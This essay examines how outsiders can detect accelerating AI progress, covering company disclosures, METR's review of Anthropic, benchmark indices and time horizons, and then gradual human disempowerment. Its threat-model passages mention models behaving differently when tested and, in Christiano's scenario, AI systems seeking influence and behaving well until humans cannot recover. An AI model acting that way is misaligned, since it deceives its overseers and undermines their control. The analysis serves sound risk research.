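The delay varies widely. On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" abilities in cyberattack, the most serious rating in its safety rules. Within a week, Axios reported that the company had slowed the release because it could not rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on September 1 OpenAI said the model had reached the threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first. Public confirmation came less than four weeks after the first suspicion because OpenAI chose to disclose what it had found.

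Outsiders who hear promptly about one model can still misjudge the whole company. In the week after August 7, OpenAI's new restrictions cut the computing power going to one kind of training for Astra-class models by 59 percent. A regulator watching only those models would have seen a sharp slowdown, but total use hardly changed because researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall.

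Evidence about automated research took longer to emerge. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development (R&D). METR published these findings on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15.

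MacAskill, Moorhouse and Grace recommend a trigger that people agree on beforehand. This threshold is close to that, but it did not prevent a dispute. In August Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less certain in its private report, where its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers the impression that the figure was comfortably below two.

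METR had unusual but incomplete access. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated purpose was to avoid helping rival developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and gives METR's main conclusions freely, so readers know what METR believes but can check only some of its reasons. Outside review still has value under such terms. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions.

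Governments mostly depend on what companies tell them, voluntarily or under reporting laws. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators can read what METR read. OpenAI argues that the law should require developers to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement in public. Until something like that happens, officials can learn little more than newspaper readers about how fast the leading companies are moving.

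### What a combined score can measure

Those who do have data need some way to turn it into an answer. The best-known summary of AI ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Its statistical model assigns each AI model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, choosing the values that best fit the results:

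expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they share no tests.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record score of 174 in November 2026, according to that month's issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain would take a little over four months, but Fable 5.2 reached 174 about two months after GPT-6 Astra came out.

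The formula also shows why tests become less useful as models improve. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1. A model at 169 should score about 48 percent and a model at 174 about 60 percent, an obvious difference. On an older benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 130, the two models should score 98.0 and 98.8 percent. A few badly worded questions could hide a gap that small. Researchers call such a test saturated. The index therefore works only as long as somebody keeps writing harder tests. For a system beyond human experts, it is unclear who could write them or mark the answers. A model may also behave differently when researchers are testing it, which would make its results a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

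Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. To say that AI is speeding up, one needs a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warmth, and AI has no such scale. A small gain on a benchmark can accompany a large gain in what a model can do, or the reverse. Benchmarks are fairly good at showing that one model is better than another, but much worse at showing by how much. If Lewis is right, a finding that progress is "twice as fast" partly reflects how the scale was built. The index would still be useful, since a jump of 30 points in six months would alarm any sensible observer whatever the units, but arguments about whether a curve has begun to bend would be weaker.

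A single number can also hide very uneven abilities. Frontier models manage some expert tasks but fail others that most people find simple. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this pattern with a profile of strengths and weaknesses. The pattern matters for warning because a model needs only one dangerous ability to do serious harm, and its average could look unremarkable at the time.

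### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's best-known measure uses a more intuitive unit, human working time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) opens with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This means the model had an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person that long, not that the model itself worked for almost five hours.

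A 50% success rate is enough for tracking a trend but too low for running a project. If a job consists of five such tasks in a row and nobody corrects the mistakes, the chance of completing all five is one in 32. The tasks used to measure the trend also come mainly from software engineering. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people for posting the rising curve as if it showed that machines will soon replace a large share of office workers, which is much more than anyone has measured.

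The time horizon also has an upper limit, set by the length of the tasks used to measure it. METR acknowledged in a February 2026 progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Once a model completes nearly all of them, researchers can no longer find the length at which it fails half the time and have to extrapolate. To measure a one-month horizon, they have to design month-long tasks and pay experts to do them. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Nobody could time people on the decade-long team projects that Genewein and colleagues use as their threshold for superintelligence.

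### How much of the research does AI do?

The most direct evidence of recursive self-improvement is how much AI contributes to making the next AI. Companies measure this in several ways. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a human, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

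A share of the work does not translate directly into speed. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before. Research then runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast:

| Share of the work AI does instantly | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26 percent | 1.35 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 80 percent | 5 times |
| 95 percent | 20 times |

Automating half of research only doubles its speed, while going from 80 to 95 percent automation quadruples it. Someone tracking the automated share each month could see a steady climb and conclude that nothing unusual was happening, just as research began to speed up sharply. The table simplifies real research, in which AI also helps with tasks it does not lead and experiments still have to wait for computers. OpenAI points out that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' effort, and that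 computing power may become the tighter limit. Either could keep the actual speed far below the table's figures.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported

OpenAI published a second report on the subject, *Research acceleration* (2026), on November 18. Without human intervention, its agents finished an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models.

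The Rundown AI notes that researchers also changed what they delegated, which could raise the success rate even if the AI did not improve. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents always succeed at 60 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of awkward ones. If 26 percent of their tasks are routine, they will succeed 23 percent of the time overall. If researchers learn to hand over more routine work, and its share rises to 72 percent, the overall success rate will rise to 46 percent. Researchers who trust their agents more may instead give them harder tasks, and then the average understates the improvement.

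In interviews, OpenAI staff criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. These interviews are weak evidence, but they concern the choice of what to try, which most measures of activity leave out.

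Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

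In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. He was describing AI that helps researchers design models, generate training data and fix faults (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He did not say that the process runs by itself, and he insisted that humans would keep overseeing it.

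The two statements are hard to reconcile completely, since Argon was one of the four Gemini 4 models. But a company can release models more often without improving them faster, and AI can contribute a great deal to one family of models without changing a trend measured over several years. Kavukcuoglu was also using a broad definition of recursive self-improvement, of the kind that divided Conitzer's working group. DeepMind's steady trend could mean that AI added little, or that research was becoming harder and AI's help kept progress from slowing. To tell which, we would need to know how fast the company would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

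### How fast is Anthropic moving?

METR tried to estimate this for Anthropic. It reviewed data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Using Anthropic's version of the ECI, it found that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. METR also saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

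The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under reasonable alternative analyses, and drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations METR offered for that drop. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case their scores are less reliable than Anthropic's and the true acceleration may be closer to Anthropic's figure. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to research with vague goals.

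The change would have been easy to miss from public data alone. Mowshowitz says that if the chart showed only released models, one could still argue that progress jumped once in the spring and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks including the internal models makes that reading untenable. He was mainly surprised that others were surprised, including people at METR, because laboratory employees had been saying much the same for months. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

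### Should outsiders believe the insiders?

Employees can sometimes tell the public what a company will not. On September 8, 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon added that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If so, the companies' public calm leads outsiders to mistake a professional manner for a lack of worry, and so helps produce the pluralistic ignorance that Latané and Darley's smoke experiment is supposed to illustrate.

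Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Another insider, Marks, said that concern was greater among more senior employees, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to Fortune (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

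Public attention had already risen sharply in September. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety in the same week as Coxon's resignation. Back in February, researchers at several companies were already voicing alarm, and OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for making sure that AGI benefits everyone. Yet Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that the subject obsessed the technology industry but "hardly registers in the White House and Congress".

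These warnings deserve more weight when they concern things insiders can observe first-hand, such as how powerful an unreleased model is, how often it breaks rules, or whether managers ignore a safety team. METR's findings suggest that those who reported a faster pace were broadly right. A forecast of extinction by 2030 deserves less weight, because working in a laboratory gives nobody direct knowledge of the future. Public warnings may also overrepresent the most worried people, who have the strongest reason to resign and talk. Those who stay are at least as likely to be biased in the other direction, because they have shares and careers to protect.

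Coxon explicitly denied the common suspicion that such warnings are advertising, on the theory that a product that might end the world must be impressive. That suspicion also fits poorly with Coxon's resignation and with Mills's sources, who want to withhold the product from sale. Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of current negligence. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* describes the worry as structural, because even a careful company may have to accept greater risks to avoid falling behind. Readers can take that argument seriously without trusting Coxon's private information, because the competition between companies is public.

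Some of the warnings come from leaders of AI companies. When OpenAI published its September figures on faster research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Pachocki's proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while. By then, it was public knowledge that leading developers were worried, but outsiders still lacked the evidence to judge whether the worry was proportionate.

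### Is an explosion the right thing to watch for?

Most of these measurements are designed to detect acceleration, on the assumption that the danger will appear as a sharp upward turn in a curve. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026) that a sudden explosion is the wrong thing to watch for. In a guest post on Smith's blog that September, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) questioned the idea that self-improving AI will suddenly take off.

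People who share that scepticism can still be worried, because steady progress also reaches dangerous levels. If serious danger began 56 points above today's best ECI score, AI improving at a steady 14 points a year would get there in four years. Anyone who had promised to act only when progress accelerated would not have acted by then. On this view, AI's level of ability and what people allow it to do at that level matter more than how quickly the rate of progress changes.

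The rate still determines how long a society has. If the same imaginary danger is four years away at the old pace, and the whole field speeds up by one of the factors in METR's analysis, the danger arrives in about 3.6 years at 1.1 times the old pace, 2.9 years at 1.4 times, 2.1 years at 1.9 times, and 1.4 years at 2.9 times. A society that had prepared its laws and institutions well enough to respond in three and a half years would be in time only at the slowest of these rates. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company, with the best data any outsider has seen, and could not rule out either end of that range.

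## Could serious harm arrive as a series of improvements?

Some researchers think the gravest harm from AI could be gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the institutions they depend on through many handovers to AI that each look useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss this possibility. It would not require a hostile machine or a sudden leap in ability, so people waiting for either could miss it. Test scores and company records also contain much less information about what people have stopped doing for themselves than about what AI can do.

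### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people control them deliberately, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They think a larger part is that these systems cannot work without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

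Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and for over a century around 60 percent of output has gone to pay for labour. If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply, wages no longer give companies this reason to make what people want. A company that insists on human decisions will lose business to rivals that don't. Some of the damage may come early, because students and employers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. The resulting shortage of skilled people then makes the handover more likely.

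Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues trace public education and wider political rights partly to this need. They point out that states funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also had automated police, it would no longer have to worry about officers refusing to break up a protest.

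Culture is the most speculative part of the argument. Until now ideas have needed human minds to spread, and beliefs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI can produce and pass on ideas without depending on human minds. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of text could later bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. This did little harm, but it is an example of a cultural pattern surviving partly because machines reproduce it easily.

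People would try to use one of these systems to repair another. If wages disappeared, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem from the economy to politics, where people's influence would already be weakening.

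### How growth could hide the loss

People could become much richer while losing control of most economic decisions. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people decide how to use 90 of them. Later it produces 1,000 units, of which people control 200 and AI systems control the rest. The usual statistics would show a boom, and people would have more than twice as much as before, but their share of economic decisions would have fallen from 90 percent to 20 percent.

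Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer secure basic necessities, for instance because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues accept that life under relative disempowerment might be no worse than it is today, but they still consider it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards the future it wanted. Someone who cares only about living standards would see no harm until disempowerment became absolute, when people would have little power left to prevent that harm.

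Wages may also be a poor warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. A government that used wages to judge whether workers were losing out would be reassured for most of that time.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar failure six years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that machine learning is best at goals that people can measure easily and soon. For example, to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less help in predicting whether Alice would create the kind of society Bob wants. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than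 their real control over resources.

In Christiano's scenario, people at first notice when a measure stops reflecting what they care about, and they correct it. As the world grows more complicated, they need AI to make the corrections, and this AI also pursues something measurable. A police force might make people feel safe by suppressing complaints. He expects many people to sense that something is wrong and demand reform without knowing what to reform. Educated people would sincerely disagree, because people really would be getting richer for a while. He suspects there may never be a point when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

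Christiano also describes a second stage, in which some AI systems seek influence for its own sake, behave well while that is useful, and stop once humans can no longer recover from a widespread failure. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that AI systems seek influence. In their version, people lose influence because of what the systems' owners are competing for, even if each system does exactly what its owner asks.

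### An example: a benefits office

An invented case shows how this could happen. A government office with 500 trained officials decides 100,000 disability claims a year, and claimants wait 60 days for an answer. The officials wrongly refuse 4,000 people a year. Half of them appeal, and human reviewers correct 80 percent of those mistakes.

The office has an AI system draft decisions for officials to sign. They nearly always agree with the drafts, so managers let them sign in batches, and later let the AI decide alone. It reads every document and wrongly refuses only 3,000 people. The office then uses the same system to review appeals. Its refusal letters are long and convincing, so only 20 percent of the people wrongly refused now appeal. It also tends to repeat its original mistake on review, and only 20 percent of those appeals succeed. As officials retire, the office stops replacing them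 and closes its training course.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 60 days | 1 day |
| Cost per claim | $400 | $40 |
| People wrongly refused | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Of these, people who appeal | 2,000 | 600 |
| Mistakes corrected on appeal | 1,600 | 120 |
| Mistakes never corrected | 2,400 | 2,880 |
| Claims that staff could decide without AI | 100,000 | 8,000 |

The AI makes a quarter fewer mistakes than the officials did, yet a fifth more people are left with a wrong decision. The office's annual report would probably not reveal this. It would list the shorter wait, the lower cost and the fall in successful appeals, which would look like evidence of better decisions. To find the 2,880 uncorrected mistakes, trained people would have to re-examine a sample of refusals by hand, but the office no longer trains people to do this.

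Taking the work back would be painful as well. The 40 remaining officials can decide 8,000 claims a year. If training enough new officials took two years, a backlog of 184,000 claims would build up. Any minister who proposed this would be asking the public to accept long delays to regain an ability that few people knew they had lost.

The office may still have made a good decision. Every successful claimant gets an answer 59 days sooner, and many people would accept 480 more uncorrected mistakes in return. The office could also keep a human appeals panel at modest cost. Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that arises when many institutions make the same decision at once. Someone who wanted to complain about the benefits office might then depend on AI systems to explain the law, report the story in the news and hear the case in court.

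They propose measuring this loss directly, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI mainly makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex laws have become. But they say that telling AI that strengthens people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence is still an unsolved research problem. The AI in the benefits office could have counted as either in the early stages, when officials still read the drafts before signing.

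### Small harms that add up

People may recognise individual harms from AI without seeing their combined effect. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe results from one abrupt, large-scale event, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence seizing power. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a long series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse.

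The final shock could be modest. An epidemic that a country would once have contained could overwhelm it if disinformation had destroyed trust in health officials, job losses had drained public finances, and repeated cyberattacks had left hospitals short of working equipment. Investigators might blame the epidemic, although the country had become fragile over many years.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that separate harms from AI could make one another worse. He assumes that no single power dominates the world, that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit, and that people can keep up with the pace of change, at least with the help of AI tools, so his argument does not depend on a sudden takeover. One of his examples is the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A rich country can absorb one such loss, but it would struggle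 more with frequent attacks while other harms were reducing its ability to respond.

Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study. He deliberately leaves out most ways AI could help, such as by improving cyber defence more than cyber attacks. We therefore cannot judge from his argument how likely the catastrophe is, because that depends on the balance between the ways AI could help and the ways it could cause harm.

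Kasirzadeh thinks researchers have made these combinations harder to see by treating AI's social harms and its existential risks as separate subjects. She cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who said his worries "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider existentially serious. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, specialists in disinformation and in cyberattacks may each correctly conclude that their own problem is survivable, while nobody studies whether a society could survive both.

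### Threats that stay in plain sight

Other slow threats have grown for years in full public view. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call them creeping crises. They define a creeping crisis as one that threatens widely shared values or systems that people need to live, and develops over time and across places. Smaller events foreshadow it, attention to it varies, and the authorities do too little about it. It has no clear beginning or end. Unlike a familiar problem such as poverty, it is new and nobody is sure how serious it will become.

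The American government began to treat AIDS as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985, though the disease had been killing Americans for years. Dutch experts had long warned about organised crime, yet politicians claimed to be shocked in September 2019 when an assassin killed a lawyer, Derk Wiersum, outside his home in Amsterdam. In both cases the warnings were public before the event that made politicians respond.

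Boin and colleagues give several reasons for such delays. The public and politicians can follow only a limited number of problems at a time, and they lose interest quickly. Public concern may not lead to action if officials have no solution to offer. An official who sees the danger may prefer not to act, because whoever takes on the problem may later be blamed. An agency is also unlikely to detect something it does not measure.

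Treating a symptom successfully can prolong the underlying problem. In the benefits office, a newspaper might report that the AI had wrongly refused a dying man's claim. The minister would apologise, pay his family and order a correction to the software. These would be the right things to do, but they would also end the coverage, and nobody would ask how many other mistakes the appeals system had missed.

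Boin and colleagues also suggest, based on research on complex systems, that a system may work at its best just before it collapses. If so, the last good moment to intervene would come when performance was excellent and hardly anyone saw a reason to. This is a theoretical idea rather than a finding about public services, many of which deteriorate visibly before they fail.

The concept of a creeping crisis is limited as a guide to the future because such crises are easiest to recognise in hindsight, once everyone knows that the response was insufficient. At any time people worry about many slow threats, and some of them will turn out to be minor. Gradual disempowerment fits the description well, but that does not make it real. The research is mainly evidence against assuming that a danger in public view is already getting the attention it deserves.

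### How quickly people get used to change

People may also stop noticing a slow change because their idea of what is normal changes with it. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared the number of posts about the weather in each county each week with local temperatures. Because some places had warmed or cooled more than others since the 1980s, they could test whether people who had lived with unusual temperatures for longer commented on them less.

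People at first posted more about the weather when it was unusually cold, but they no longer did so in counties that had been unusually cold for more than five years in a row. They seemed to judge the weather against what they remembered from two to eight years earlier, especially two to four. However, extreme temperatures still made the tone of their posts about other things more negative after five to ten years, even though they had stopped remarking on the weather.

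Moore and colleagues model the sense of normal in a given year *y* as a weighted average of past temperatures *T*, with weights that add up to 1:

normal in year *y* = *w*₂*T*(*y* − 2) + *w*₃*T*(*y* − 3) + … + *w*₈*T*(*y* − 8)

When change is steady, people with this kind of memory notice how fast it is happening but not how far it has gone. Suppose temperatures rise by 0.05 °C a year and people's memories reach back four years on average. Each year will then seem 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 °C warmer than normal. The 80th year, when the total rise has reached 4 °C, will seem no more unusual than the tenth. When Moore and colleagues applied their model to climate projections with high emissions, 26 percent of years in this century still seemed cooler than expected.

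This was an observational study, and people who don't tweet about the weather may still know that the climate is changing. The estimates for hot weather were less precise than those for cold. The study covered average temperatures rather than storms, fires or floods, which may be harder to get used to.

The way slow change is presented also affects how serious people think it is. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) told 799 participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of the town's winter temperatures over 80 years. The others saw only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trends in the two sets of graphs equally strong. On a scale of 1 to 10, people who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, while those who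 saw temperatures rated it at 6.6. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more than the temperature group did.

A further experiment suggested a reason. Participants were asked whether the data contained a point of pronounced change, and 73 percent of those who saw the lake data said yes, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures, even though the probability of freezing had declined gradually. Liu and colleagues found that a statistical model designed to detect sudden changes made a similar mistake, because it could treat a gradual rise in temperature as ordinary variation but could not do this as easily with yes-or-no data.

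The yes-or-no graphs therefore worked partly by creating a false impression, and Liu and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of data where possible. The difference was less than one point out of ten, and people who saw the temperature graphs were far from indifferent. Participants looked at 80 years of data in one sitting, whereas people living through a change see it a little at a time. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasts or leads anyone to act.

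Neither study involved AI, and their results apply to it only in part. AI has changed a great deal within the two to eight years that people seem to use as a baseline. In late 2026, someone comparing the present with six years ago is thinking of a time before ChatGPT. Shifting baselines therefore seem unlikely to hide rapid gains in what AI can do. They could more easily hide slow changes in institutions, such as the disappearance of officials who can decide a claim. These changes may cause no discomfort at first, since most claimants are pleased to get a quick answer.

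Liu and colleagues' results suggest that yes-or-no questions would make such a loss easier to see. "Could the office work for a month without AI?" is clearer to most people than a percentage of automated decisions. But the answer would depend on the threshold someone chose, and a switch from yes to no could suggest a crisis after only a small change.

### AI as a normal technology

Slow change gives societies more time to respond, and some researchers expect them to use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic government intervention or a technical breakthrough, and that its main effects on society will take decades. The term does not imply that AI is unimportant, since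 they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three processes that people often confuse. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations learn to use the products. A sudden advance in methods does not produce equally sudden advances in products or their use. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. Factories benefited only after their owners rearranged the buildings, retrained workers and changed how they managed production.

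Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as assessing whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple techniques that were decades old. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn from millions of crashes the way a chess program learns from lost games.

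Societies also correct mistakes as they go. A widely sold tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators added rules that halt trading when prices move too sharply.

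Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep finding work. When a machine takes over a task, that task becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. They predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. If they are right, the need for people that Kulveit and colleagues consider so important will continue, but for different work. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, though they accept that it could still bring familiar harms such as inequality.

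### What has happened since

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence was soon out of date. They wrote in the essay that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. A year later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and within six months it went from leading almost none of the company's AI research and development to leading about a quarter. At Anthropic, at least, working practices changed greatly within months.

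However, their theory would predict the fastest adoption in this kind of setting. Programmers can test code immediately, errors usually do little harm, and the company was using its own product. A hospital or a court has none of these advantages. Google DeepMind's experience also supports their theory. AI wrote most of its code without significantly speeding up its progress, which shows that people can adopt a technology widely long before it transforms their results.

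Kapoor and Narayanan have since restated their position with Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They now stress that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still expect the speed of its effects on society to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Their argument no longer relies on doubts about what AI can do, so further impressive test results would weaken it less.

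A harder problem for their view is that gradual disempowerment is supposed to be slow, and extra time helps only if people see a reason to use it. The sepsis tool flooded doctors with false alarms, and every trader in the market could see the flash crash. The benefits office produces no such visible failure. Its mistakes fall on people who do not know they have a good case, while everyone else sees an improved service. Slow adoption might even make matters worse in one respect, because it would give people time to accept the changes as normal.

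The two sides also disagree about whether there will always be work left for people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines replaced particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move to more complex ones. AI that can do nearly all intellectual work could also take over the new tasks, including most of the supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, incoherent. If AI never becomes capable of nearly everything, their optimism about work is well founded. If it does, it will differ from electric motors, which could not manage the factories they powered, and the history of electricity will be a much weaker guide.

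### Would people let it happen?

Other objections concern how passive people can seem in these scenarios. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. In real societies, harm also provokes opposition. Workers organise, voters change governments and customers turn against products. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who compares inventing a technology to opening a door that people can then decide whether to go through.

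Jedlička also argues that people react to what they believe about a technology, not only to what it does. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. In the same way, the expectation of superintelligence could cause strikes, political movements or conflict well before anyone builds it. He calls this kind of disruption a "social singularity". He thinks that trends can reverse and that a smooth slide into dependence is only one of many possible futures.

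Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies and countries that resist the pressure to use AI will tend to lose out to those that give in. Christiano had likewise expected countries that slowed down to fall behind. So the disagreement is over whether resistance would succeed. History supports Jedlička's point that people often fight over new technology. But he treats his historical cases mainly as illustrations, and he has not shown that those who resist would win against competitors who had gained a large advantage from the technology.

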